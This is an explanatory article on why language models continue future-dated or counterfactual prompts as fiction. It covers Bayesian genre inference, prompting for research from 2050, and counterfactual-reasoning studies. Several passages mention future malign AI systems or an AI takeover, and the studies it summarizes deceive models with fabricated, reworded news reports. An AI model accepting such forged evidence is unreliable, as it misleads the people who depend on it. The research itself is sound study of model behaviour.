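# Language models treating future-dated or counterfactual prompts as fiction

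## How a language model decides what kind of document it is reading

A language model is a computer program that estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, much of it from the internet, including news reports, novels, laboratory notes and satire. The kind of document heavily affects what comes next, so a model must infer the kind from the text so far in order to predict well. A page dated 2035, or a sober report of an event that never happened, resembles what novelists, forecasters and pranksters write, and a model may continue it as they would.

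Treating future-dated or counterfactual prompts as fiction does no harm to most users. But it hinders people who hope to get useful text, such as the research of a later decade, by giving a model the first lines of a document from a future or altered world. Some of them expect that a prompt with enough evidence of authenticity will solve the problem. Others think no prompt can, and still others think the solution is to change how developers train the model.

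### Predictors, base models and assistants

A *predictor* is a language model viewed as a system that estimates which text is likely to follow a given text. The user supplies a *prompt*, and the model adds a *continuation*. In training, the model receives the first part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce a long continuation, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats.

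Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this stage *pre-training*, and they call a model that has had no other training a *base model*. A base model completes documents, so it may well follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn a base model into an assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude, through *fine-tuning*, which is later training that shapes the model's behaviour, for instance on example answers or human ratings.

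Base models and chat assistants are more alike than they look. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model without fine-tuning by writing the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, then letting the model write the assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly refines the character whose lines the model predicts, though they are unsure how complete this account is. A chatbot also gets most of its knowledge of the world from pretraining, as *preface to simulacra and simulators* points out. So the way a base model sorts documents may matter for assistants too.

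A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training text ends. Anthropic's overview page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for that model, which the company released on September 1, 2026. A model can learn about later events only through its prompt. When Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on July 1, it had to tell Claude about both events in a written notice. According to the notice, quoted in Willison (2026), Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

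A single date does not fully describe a model's knowledge cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) examined when various models' knowledge of particular sources, such as Wikipedia, ends. For many models, especially newer ones, that date differed greatly from the cutoff their developers reported. One cause was that the dates on large web scrapes do not match the dates of their contents.

A *future-dated prompt* appears to have been written after the model's training cutoff. Mild cases are common, such as this week's email pasted into an assistant. A *counterfactual prompt* states as fact something that did not or could not happen.

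### Why anyone would prompt with a page from 2050

*Conditioning* a predictor means giving it some text or observation and taking what it then predicts is likely. The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that announces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid struck the Earth. A powerful enough predictor would have to estimate the most likely events leading to such a broadcast, including how society changed as the asteroid approached and when communications failed, and then write something that fits.

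Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, build a research strategy on this. Their example is to ask a predictor for what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050. The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. To continue such a page in earnest, the model must infer a plausible course of events between now and 2050 and then produce what researchers are most likely to have written by the end of it. If the model is good enough, its users get research that people have not yet written. (Whether they should want it is another matter. Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic on whether to predict the future at all, because the future may contain malign AI systems whose output nobody should read.)

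Asking a language model for excellent research may not produce it, because a predictor aims at likely text and excellent research is rare. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model began by writing that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, as most articles under that heading would. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is a research group in the field) and added a heading for an introduction. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, and it outlined one. The added words had changed the kind of document the model produced. The example is somewhat weak because this version of GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and because a text that claims to solve a problem need not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

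In the same paper, a *camera* is the process that, according to a predictor's model, collected its data. For a language model, this process runs from events in the world, through what people put on the internet, to the scraping and filtering that produce the training text. The predictor estimates what the camera would record, so a user can condition it on the appearance of a page about a discovery but never directly on the discovery.

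### From the opening to the kind of document

One formula describes how a predictor should handle its uncertainty about what it has in front of it:

P(continuation | prompt) = sum over kinds of [ P(kind | prompt) × P(continuation | kind, prompt) ]

The vertical bar means "given". To predict a continuation, the model averages how likely it would be in each kind of document that the prompt might open, weighting each kind by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight, P(kind | prompt), is proportional to P(kind) × P(prompt | kind), which is how common the kind is multiplied by how often documents of that kind open this way.

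Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same equation with a hidden "concept" in place of the kind of document. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 favoured "Polish". On their account, the model has inferred that the lines share a pattern familiar from Wikipedia biographies, where nationality follows name. The prompt as a whole doesn't resemble a biography, which wouldn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. They prove, for a simplified world of artificial documents, that the model can still infer the right concept despite this kind of mismatch as examples accumulate.

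*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes training in which each sequence comes from a newly invented artificial language. The model can't memorise the languages, so it can only improve its predictions by inferring the language from the earlier part of each sequence. The best possible predictor averages the predictions of every candidate language, weighted by how well each explains the tokens so far. As it sees more tokens, the weight shifts towards the language that produced them.

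Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but it fits some of their behavior. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small fine-tuned model, up to 128 example answers written as if by someone with an unusual personality, such as a narcissist. They also directly altered the model's internal activations. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts when evidence accumulates against a low starting probability. A Bayesian formula fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. The hidden variable in this experiment was a personality, so the result supports the formula more than any claim about documents.

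In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's genre from the internal activations of the model Mistral-7B alone. With five well-separated genres, including narrative, instructions and computer code, the best classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.98. With eight overlapping kinds of web page, it reached 0.71. Classifiers that used a copy of the network with random weights did worse in both cases, so some of the genre information came from the model's training. However, neither set of labels separates true reports from invented ones, which is the distinction that matters for a page dated 2050.

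### A worked count

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's training data contains 10,000 texts dated at least ten years after they were written. Of these, 6,000 are stories, 3,000 are forecasts, 999 are jokes, and one is a laboratory report from 2019 whose author mistyped the year as 2091.

If the next future-dated text comes from the same source, the model should expect a story with probability 0.6, a forecast with probability 0.3, a joke with probability 0.0999 and a dating error with probability 0.0001. The odds are 9,999 to 1 that the author was imagining the date. The exception, the dating error, is a *genuine record*, a document written by someone in the situation it describes, but it describes a laboratory in 2019 rather than the future.

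A prompt may read like a dry research note. Stories seldom open that way, forecasts do so more often, and a mislabelled report certainly does.

| Kind of text | Count | Share that opens like a research note | Texts that remain | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 15% |
| Forecast | 3,000 | 1 in 100 | 30 | 75% |
| Joke | 999 | 1 in 333 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Dating error | 1 | 1 in 1 | 1 | 2.5% |

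The dry style has raised the probability of a dating error 250-fold, but it is still low. Suppose that the continuation reports experimental results in 10% of forecasts, 20% of stories, 20% of jokes and 80% of dating errors. Weighted by the probability of each kind of document, these add up to 0.075 + 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.14. The model will report results about one time in seven, and in only a seventh of those cases will it be imitating an author who had run an experiment. The first sentences it writes then become part of the prompt and change the probabilities again, so a continuation that starts as a forecast tends to stay one.

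Training data collected up to June 2026 cannot contain a genuine record from 2050. For dates before the cutoff, genuine records would outnumber fiction. The web holds vast numbers of pages written in 2015 that carry that date, and comparatively few older stories set in that year.

If none of 10,000 texts comes from 2050, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something not yet seen, gives a probability of 1 in 10,002 that the next one does. But the rule assumes that the next text comes from the same source as the others. If that source is a collection that stopped for good in 2026, the probability is exactly zero, and no evidence in the prompt can raise it, because the evidence only multiplies the starting probability. The proof by Xie and colleagues has a matching condition that the right concept must be among those to which the model already gives some weight.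 If the source is the web at whatever time it is scraped, pages from 2050 will eventually appear, so their probability is positive, but the count can't determine its value.

Hubinger and colleagues see reasons for a model to leave open the possibility that a future-dated document is genuine. Its training text spans many dates, it must be somewhat uncertain when collection stopped, and developers sometimes train a model on one year's data and fine-tune it on the next year's. These reasons seem to support a date a year or two past the cutoff better than one 25 years past it.

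### Four readings of the same page

A prompt might open as an Alignment Forum post dated March 2050 and describe a new method for checking what an AI system is trying to do. A language model could read this prompt in at least four ways, each leading to a different continuation.

The user hopes the model will treat the prompt as a real document from the future. The model would then continue it with its best estimate of what a researcher in 2050 would write after about twenty-four more years of research.

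The model may instead treat the page as coming from a *counterfactual present*, an altered version of today's world in which such a page exists, perhaps because the field has made unusual progress or the date is a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model could assign a higher probability to someone having produced the work now than to a page from the future having entered the training data. The model then continues the page as a sincere author would, but one who knows only what people know today. For a counterfactual prompt with no future date, this may be what the user wanted.

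A model may also read a prompt as fiction, parody, or open speculation by forecasters. In an example from the same paper, the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit a serious prompt and an April Fools' Day post equally well. These readings are hard to separate from the counterfactual present, because people in the present write the stories about 2050. Small inconsistencies also make fiction a more likely reading. For example, a video with subtle violations of the laws of physics is more likely to be a scene from an animated film than footage of a universe where those laws fail.

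Finally, the page may be a prompt or a test. The web contains many examples of people prompting language models, and a page that is improbable enough is more likely to be one of these than a report of real events. The natural continuation of a prompt is more of the same prompt, so Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model would write whatever its user might have typed next.

A model is *reading as fiction*, in the broad sense, when it continues the page as a story, speculation, parody or test instead of as a genuine record. This can be hard to spot because a competent novelist, a present-day researcher and a researcher in 2050 might all begin the post with the same sober summary. Their versions would differ only when they reached the details of the method.

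## The view that the prompt needs more evidence of authenticity

On this view, a model may continue a page dated 2050 as a story because the prompt contains too little evidence that the page is genuine. A title and a date fit many kinds of document, most of them invented, so a model that spreads its probability over all of them is predicting well. The user can supply the missing evidence by adding details that a genuine record would have and that a story, forecast or joke would probably lack.

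*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (July 2022) gives the account of prompting from which this view follows. In this account, a prompt describes some property of the world, and the model draws on the worlds that have this property, weighting each by how likely it was to begin with. A prompt for the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike therefore produces a broadcast from a world much like ours, apart from the asteroid. The weighting does not favour the outcome the user would like best. In the essay's example, a request for a lot of paperclips produces somebody who goes to a store and buys them.

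The most likely situation that fits a prompt may not be the one the user intended. The essay illustrates this with a scene from the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which someone with a time machine arranges matters so that a note from his future self should contain a password. The note instead reads "Do not mess with time", which also fits everything he arranged and was easier to bring about. Similarly, a user who asks for a page from 2050 may get a short story, because a story also fits the prompt and is more likely than a real page from 2050.

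In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) advised writing prompts that are "inconsistent with undesired continuations" as well as consistent with the desired one, because a model's output covers the ways *any* person might have continued the prompt. They tested several prompts for French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models. OpenAI's own prompt, without examples, scored 15.9 and 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A prompt describing a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase" scored 26.5 and 32.9. But a bare layout with the names of the two languages and some colons did about as well, at 23.5 and 33.3. So a longer or more flattering prompt isn't necessarily better, and a few words can be enough if they rule out the undesired continuations.

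Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, applied the same thinking to research. His prompt introduces Alice, who calls herself the world's best alignment researcher. The model might treat her claim as true or as overconfidence. To make overconfidence less likely, Jermyn puts 132 mathematical theorems with her proofs before the introduction. To get an Alice better than any living researcher, he instead reports that she solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers confirmed her solutions. The user doesn't need to know any of the solutions to write this version, but a report of proofs is much easier to invent than 132 correct proofs.

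### What each addition rules out

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Specifying reality rather than fiction". Their example is the textbook "with endorsements" that could equally be an April Fools' joke. They suggest conditioning on more observations of the post and its reception. They list several but don't match each one to a rival reading, though doing so is easy enough.

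Seeing the post on several different days makes it less likely to be a hoax that its author soon took down or a page that appeared by mistake. It barely lowers the chance that the post is from a novel, because a novel stays online for years.

The post did not go up on April 1st, which counts against the April Fools' reading but almost no other. Including the date takes little effort, though, and it addresses what is probably the most common kind of joke textbook.

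Detailed technical analysis by other people is better evidence. A parody rarely has enough content for anyone to analyse, and a crank's textbook would attract a different sort of analysis. If the prompt quotes reviewers who work through a particular proof and disagree about its third step, the text is less likely to be a parody or the work of a crank.

News reports from reliable outlets are evidence that somebody took a document seriously at the time. In most of a model's training text, sober coverage of a scientific result means that somebody at least announced one, although reporters sometimes fall for jokes.

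Lastly, alignment researchers could cryptographically sign statements that the textbook contains a valid solution. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature is evidence that the endorsement wasn't invented, which the title alone can't provide, but the researchers could still be mistaken about the solution.

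Most of these observations come after the textbook's publication, but they are still evidence about the textbook. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure. If someone digs it up in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely there yesterday. A model can make the same kind of inference about the book from its reviews.

All five additions help to separate a serious textbook from an unserious one. None of them shows that the textbook comes from 2050 rather than from an altered version of today, which is a separate difficulty for anyone who wants the later research. (Labels that state a text's date and web address might help, if developers include them in training.)

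### The two GPT-3.5 prompts

The paper uses the two GPT-3.5 prompts described earlier, one with only a title and one with "ARC Technical Report" before the title, to show that a few words of context can change how the model interprets a prompt. The added words make it unlikely that the text is a general-interest article, which is where one would expect to read that no single solution exists.

Hubinger and colleagues used the model text-davinci-003 at temperature zero, which means always taking the most probable next token. They report that each sample was their first attempt. They also tried some of the prompts on a base model, davinci. Its output at temperature zero was mostly repetition and memorised text, but a real solution also seemed unlikely to follow the bare title with this model.

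According to a footnote to the same passage, an earlier version of the paper had an example that added a future date instead of the ARC label. The authors removed it after further tests convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

The paper also cautions that the report in the surviving example may not be the model's best attempt at a solution, and the report's wording gives some reason for doubt. It promises "a set of principles and strategies" and a discussion of their implications, but names none of them. Many real introductions are this vague, but the introduction to a report with no substance would be too.

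### Adding up the evidence

The main attraction of this view is arithmetical. It is easiest to see in odds, where 1:1,000 means one genuine record for every thousand documents that are something else. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | genuine) / P(observation | not genuine)

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the odds that a textbook is genuine start at 1 to 1,000, and the user adds a technical review, a news report and an endorsement. Each of these accompanies 90% of genuine textbooks and 9% of the others, so each is ten times as likely to appear if the textbook is genuine.

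If the three observations are independent, their ratios multiply. Independence here means that a genuine textbook with a review is no more likely to have a news report than a genuine textbook without a review, and that the same is true of textbooks that aren't genuine. The odds that the textbook is genuine go from 1:1,000 to 1:100, then to 1:10, and then to 1:1. Two more observations of the same strength would raise the odds to 100:1.

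This is why a very low starting probability need not worry the view's supporters. Each independent observation improves the odds by another factor of ten, so nine are enough to make odds of one to a billion even. The user needs only one more observation for each tenfold increase in the initial improbability.

The calculation depends heavily on the observations being independent. Suppose that 9% of the documents that aren't genuine come from a forger who always supplies a review, a news report and an endorsement, and that the other 91% have none of these. Each observation still accompanies 90% of genuine textbooks and 9% of the other documents, but the three together now change the odds quite differently.

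| Observations in the prompt | Odds if independent | Odds if one forger writes all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1,000 | 1:1,000 |
| Review | 1:100 | 1:100 |
| Review and news report | 1:10 | 1:111 |
| Review, news report and endorsement | 1:1 | 1:123 |

The review rules out 910 of the thousand false documents, because only the forger's 90 have one. The news report then rules out none of those 90, since the forger always writes one, but it does rule out the tenth of genuine textbooks that lack one. The endorsement has the same effect. The second and third observations therefore slightly lower the odds that the textbook is genuine. All three together raise those odds about eightfold instead of a thousandfold, and more material from the same forger would only reduce the gain.

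If every false document came from such a forger, even the first review would be worthless as evidence. A prompt is close to that case, because one user typed all of it. If the model considers that the whole page might be somebody's prompt, that hypothesis predicts the review, the news report and the endorsement perfectly well.

The prompt would be more convincing if it included evidence that a forger can't produce. A valid digital signature would qualify if the model can check it, and so would Jermyn's 132 proofs, whose correctness doesn't depend on who typed them. But the user, like a forger, lacks the secret keys and would have to persuade the researchers who hold them to sign a statement about a textbook they have never seen. Hubinger and colleagues consider leaving out whatever is impossible to fake, so that the model has to fill the gap with its own guesses. They add that the gap might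 itself reveal that the prompt is fake, since the missing details would be exactly the ones that are hard to fake.

### How models weigh several reports

Several 2026 papers bear on the empirical question of whether real models are easy for a forger to deceive. A model that treats reports from a shared source as independent counts the same evidence twice, an error usually called double counting (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*).

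Some models accept false claims more often when the prompt repeats the same evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each with one or more made-up news reports, and asked whether the claim was true. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports under the names of different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

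The researchers then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note had little effect on the two smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. This was too skeptical, though it may look like the right answer to the forger problem. Three copies of one report should count for about as much as one report, which this model had accepted 64% of the time. It also rejected true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than counting the sources.

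A user trying to deceive a model would probably reword a false report rather than paste the same text three times. When the three reports differed in wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim and phi4 accepted 97% of them, though nothing showed that anyone had gathered the information independently. These figures suggest that one person could usually deceive either model by writing three versions of the same false report.

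But a claim about an invented person is easy for a model to accept, because nothing in its training contradicts it. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims about known facts, and three differently worded reports raised acceptance from 6% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 7% to 25% in phi4. A page dated 2050 probably belongs with these harder cases, because it conflicts with what a model has learned about the dates of documents. None of the four models tested is current, and they were asked whether claims were true, which isn't quite the same as continuing a document in earnest.

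The source of a report also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional entities, attributed to fictional sources. The models tended to favor government agencies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. This supports the advice to include news reports, though the newspapers in the study were fictional. Repeating the less credible source's information could also reverse the preference. A well-known outlet's name doesn't always help either. When Metales and colleagues attributed identical text to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the claims, compared with 90% from unknown outlets.

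It is less clear that models update as far as the worked example requires, which is a factor of 1,000 in the odds, or 30 decibans (ten decibans make a tenfold change). *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how much a series of sixteen pieces of scientific evidence shifted various models towards the truth. Qwen3 moved furthest, by an average of 4.37 decibans, or a factor of about 2.7, and Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39 decibans, or a factor of about 1.4. The evidence may not have justified larger shifts. In the personality experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, evidence also had diminishing returns, with twice as many examples adding less than twice as much to the log odds.

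Another result points the other way. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model that already leans towards one answer receives another from outside. They describe the outcome with a formula:

log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the evidence

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. The measured values on arithmetic problems were between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own starting opinion too little weight. If the same held for kinds of document, starting odds of 1:1,000 would count as only 1:89 with w at 0.65, and as 1:4 with w at 0.20. The user would then need much less evidence than the worked example suggests. That assumption is doubtful, because a suggested answer to an arithmetic problem has little in common with a review of an imaginary textbook.

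### "Getting more cameras"

Hubinger and colleagues list the confusion of fact with fiction among the "minor challenges". They think it is unlikely to be very severe in the long run, because "getting more cameras", meaning conditioning on enough observations to identify what the user wants, should solve it. This is mathematically correct if the observations are independent and the starting probability that the prompt is authentic is above zero.

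The conclusion assumes a lot about what a user can condition on. The paper supposes throughout that a user can impose almost any observation, and it describes cameras "as extensive as possible", including one that points at a researcher's desk. It acknowledges that current models fall short of this. For instance, a user might want to condition on an article having appeared at nytimes.com, but can only type the words "New York Times". The paper's defence is that if people can build such a camera, developers can add its output to the training data. That is reasonable, but it makes part of the solution a change to training, which a user with only a text box can't make.

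This view also assumes that the model treats the added observations as something its camera recorded. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any trick will keep a powerful model from recognising a prompt as a prompt. They hope that a model will recognise it and still predict what would follow if the observations were real, which they call "at least quite plausible". They expect AI companies to work on the problem for commercial reasons, because a model that merely extends its user's prompt is of little use.

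Jermyn's most ambitious prompt describes a world that restricts computing from the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment, and publishes a proven textbook in the year 4000, which machines and outside researchers then check for another century. He would sample several such textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them. This requires the language model to keep modeling the world well whatever the prompt contains, and he admits that "a lot rides" on that. Each added century also makes the prompt less plausible, so the detail could make the model more likely to treat it as fiction, which the detail was meant to prevent. A more basic objection is that somebody alive today could have written every word of the prompt except the signatures, so a good predictor will continue it as that person would.

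## The view that prompts return only what people in our world would write

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that no prompt, however detailed, can supply some of what users want. In *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close* (2022), he considers having a model simulate alignment researchers and letting them solve the alignment problem. He ranks this as the best of what he calls "Dumb Alignment Ideas", since the simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones.

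Ideally, a computer would run copies of the researchers' minds for a long time in a stable environment that suits research. People usually have in mind the easier method of prompting a GPT-style model for one of Wentworth's own posts from 2050. He considers the two "radically different". Whoever runs the copies chooses their environment and can leave an AI takeover out of it. Someone who prompts for a 2050 post gets one from whatever future the model expects, even if a hostile AI wrote the posts in that future.

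Wentworth argues that a prompt can't provide text from a world other than ours. A model learns the distribution of text that our world produces, and a prompt narrows it to texts from our world that begin in a certain way. If a page is headed "2050, thirty years after the world made AI safe", its writer is somebody alive today who is imagining 2050, and a model that predicts well will write what this person would write. People today don't know what researchers in that world would have discovered, which is what the user wanted to learn.

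### Conditioning and counterfactual queries

The argument depends on a distinction between learning that something is true and making it true. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues illustrate it in *CoBe* with an old example from philosophy. Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy, Kennedy died, and the example assumes that nobody else fired.

Someone who knows only that Kennedy died, and then learns that Oswald didn't shoot him, should conclude that somebody else did. This is conditioning. A counterfactual query asks what would have happened if Oswald hadn't fired, given everything that did happen. Kennedy would have lived, because Oswald acted alone. In symbols, the two queries are:

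conditioning: P(text | Oswald does not shoot, Kennedy dies)

counterfactual: P(text once we set "Oswald does not shoot" | Oswald shot, Kennedy died, nobody else shot)

Answering the second, counterfactual question takes three steps. One first infers the background circumstances from what actually happened, then changes the one event without changing what led to it, and finally works out the consequences. Anything the change could not have affected stays as it was.

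Conditioning also works backwards, from an event to its likely causes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predictor conditioned on Evan Hubinger having left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If it has information that he grew up there, it may infer an earthquake. A counterfactual query would instead suppose that he left without implying an earthquake.

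The same paper describes prompting as sampling from a "counterfactual world" in which the prompt's words entered the training data. Its apparent conflict with Wentworth's claim is mostly about the word "counterfactual". The paper also says that a good predictor returns whichever states of the world would most likely have produced the observation, which is conditioning. For a page presented as coming from a safer 2050, the most likely such state may well be one in which somebody made the page up.

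### The objection from fiction

In the comments, a reader objected that models have plenty of text about other worlds to learn from. Novels are set in them, and historical or mistaken texts don't describe the world as it is now. The reader admitted that the necessary prompts were clumsy in 2022, but expected larger models and better prompting methods to help. If a post from 2050 was too far from the training data, the reader suggested asking for a post by someone who had already spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment.

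Wentworth replied that fiction writers live in our world too. Novels about 2050 contain a lot of information about how people today imagine 2050, but none from 2050 itself.

The reader then described the objection in terms of how the model interprets its prompt. A model given "A lesswrong post from a researcher in 2050" might interpret it as "a fiction story" and supply tropes and a plot, or as "a factual post, from 2050" and extrapolate current trends to something realistic. A user can't set this interpretation directly, but should be able to get close with enough prompting. The reader asked whether Wentworth disagreed with this part, and he said he did.

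His explanation, however, concedes half of the point. He agreed that a prompt could plausibly get a model to the interpretation "a LessWrong post from 2050". The training data contains posts from a fairly broad range of dates, so a model could learn how they change over time and extend the change forward. What he found implausible was the safe environment. All the training data comes from one world, so nothing in it varies between a world where AI is going to take over and a world where it isn't. (He assumes that ours is on track for a takeover, and says that otherwise none of this matters.)

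This concession is easy to miss because the essay's own example of a prompt that is bound to fail has a future date. But it means that future-dated and counterfactual prompts may fail for different reasons. The model has seen text from many dates and might extrapolate to a later one, but it has no comparable series to extrapolate from when the prompt describes a safer world.

### A test of the concession about dates

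Nobody can yet compare a model's account of 2050 with real records from that year, but we can make this comparison for the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then dated the results using a second model they had trained to estimate publication dates from prose.

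The guesses for real passages were most often in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations were most often in the twenty-first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of guesses, which would be zero if their distributions were identical, was 0.310 when the prompt had one example of period prose and 0.350 when it had twenty, so more evidence about the period didn't help. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand period passages reduced the divergence to 0.002.

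The dating model probably relied on coarse features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also tested people. For this test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages. They then showed experts four answers to the same question, one of them from a period book, and asked which was authentic.

| Source of the answer | How often experts picked it as authentic |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
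| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period text | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

Some answers included remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which only a later writer could make. Up to 20% of answers had such disclaimers, depending on the model.

This result suggests that a date in the prompt may not be enough. GPT-4o's output still read like modern prose, even though its training data very probably included genuine writing from before 1914, whereas no model has been trained on any from 2050. But the result supports Wentworth less than it appears to, because GPT-4o is a chat assistant that its developers fine-tuned to write in a particular modern voice. That fine-tuning, rather than prompting itself, may be the cause, so a base model would have been a fairer test.

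### If the starting probability is zero

The argument is strongest when a model assigns zero probability to the possibility the user wants it to consider, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. The zero applies to the document's origin, so it is compatible with a language model giving every possible next token a probability above zero. The model can assign some probability to any sentence and still treat every sentence as written by someone in our world.

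Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assigns a 90% probability that a page dated 2050 was written by a novelist and a 10% probability that it was written by a careful impersonator of future researchers. The user then adds evidence that is a thousand times more likely to appear on the impersonator's page than on the novelist's. This raises the impersonator's probability to about 99%. The prompt has worked in the sense that the model will no longer write a story, but it will instead write a sober, well-informed guess by somebody who lives today.

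If a real researcher in 2050 has a starting probability of one in a million, and the evidence fits this researcher exactly as well as it fits the impersonator, the researcher's probability rises to about one in 100,000 as the novelist's falls toward zero. Further evidence of the same kind can't raise it much beyond that. So besides a starting probability above zero, the user needs evidence that a skilled impersonator couldn't supply.

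A model probably doesn't start with zero probability that a text comes from 2050, since its training text contains many dates. Hubinger and colleagues also hold that a good predictor should give some credence to things it has no examples of, though they were discussing text by superintelligent AI. These points mean that a model could in principle allow for genuine future text, but they don't show that any particular model does.

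The probability a model assigns to a safer world depends on when that world diverged from ours. If it diverged before the training cutoff, for instance because nobody ever built a language model, it contradicts much of the training text and its probability is practically zero. But a world that matches ours up to the cutoff and turns out well afterwards is one of our own possible futures.

In an example from Wentworth's essay, a model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI. That is well above zero, and ordinary conditioning can raise it. Another commenter on the essay described giving the model a series of plausible weather reports in which rain falls on the right districts on the right days. The rain changes who votes, the winners regulate AI tightly, and the model ends up predicting a safer world without any change to its internals. The commenter conceded that the model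 might take the pattern as evidence that a powerful AI was controlling the weather. Even so, the example seems to expose a real flaw in the claim that no prompt can make a model predict a safer world. It doesn't settle whether the model can predict what people in that world would write.

### Whether a model can combine causes it has learned

Wentworth says that the training data has "exactly zero variation" between our world and a safer one. This is true of whole worlds but much less true of the conditions within them. The data covers fields with strict safety rules, such as aviation, and fields with hardly any. It also covers decades with plentiful and scarce research money, and researchers who worked with and without deadlines. A model that had learned how each of these conditions affects research could combine their effects to predict the research of a field that never existed.

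Wentworth writes that no string of text would make a model produce writing from another world, then calls the claim "slightly too strong". One string that would work is a computer program that specifies a simulation of researchers in a safe environment, since its output would be their writing. He adds that nobody could find this program without separately working out how to simulate researchers. But a model that had learned enough about causes would already have done part of that work during training.

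*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if somebody changes something) and counterfactuals (how a past case would have gone if something had been different). Two causal models can agree on the first two levels and differ on the third, which is a theoretical reason for caution.

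In a drug trial, half of the patients who take the drug might recover, along with half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. Every trial would come out the same in both cases. But without the drug, a patient who took it and recovered would still have recovered in the first case, and would have stayed ill in the second.

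This seems less of an obstacle for Wentworth's researchers than for the patient. Someone who wants research from a safer 2050 will accept any plausible safer 2050, so their question is about intervention. Training text is also full of reported interventions, including many drug trials.

Raghavan and colleagues measured how well models do a small version of this. They gave models 2,377 scenarios, averaging 38 words, and asked them to rewrite each one as it would have gone if one event had been different. A rewrite counted as correct only if it changed everything the new event would affect and left the rest alone. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 53.94%. The best of the smaller models, Gemma-27B, scored 48.48%.

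Many of the errors look like conditioning. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The models had to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. The bone should have stayed broken and the staff should have been alarmed, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact, which makes physiotherapy a sensible choice. It changed the past to explain the new event, just as a predictor might invent an earthquake to explain why Hubinger moved. A common error across the models was altering events that the change could not have affected.

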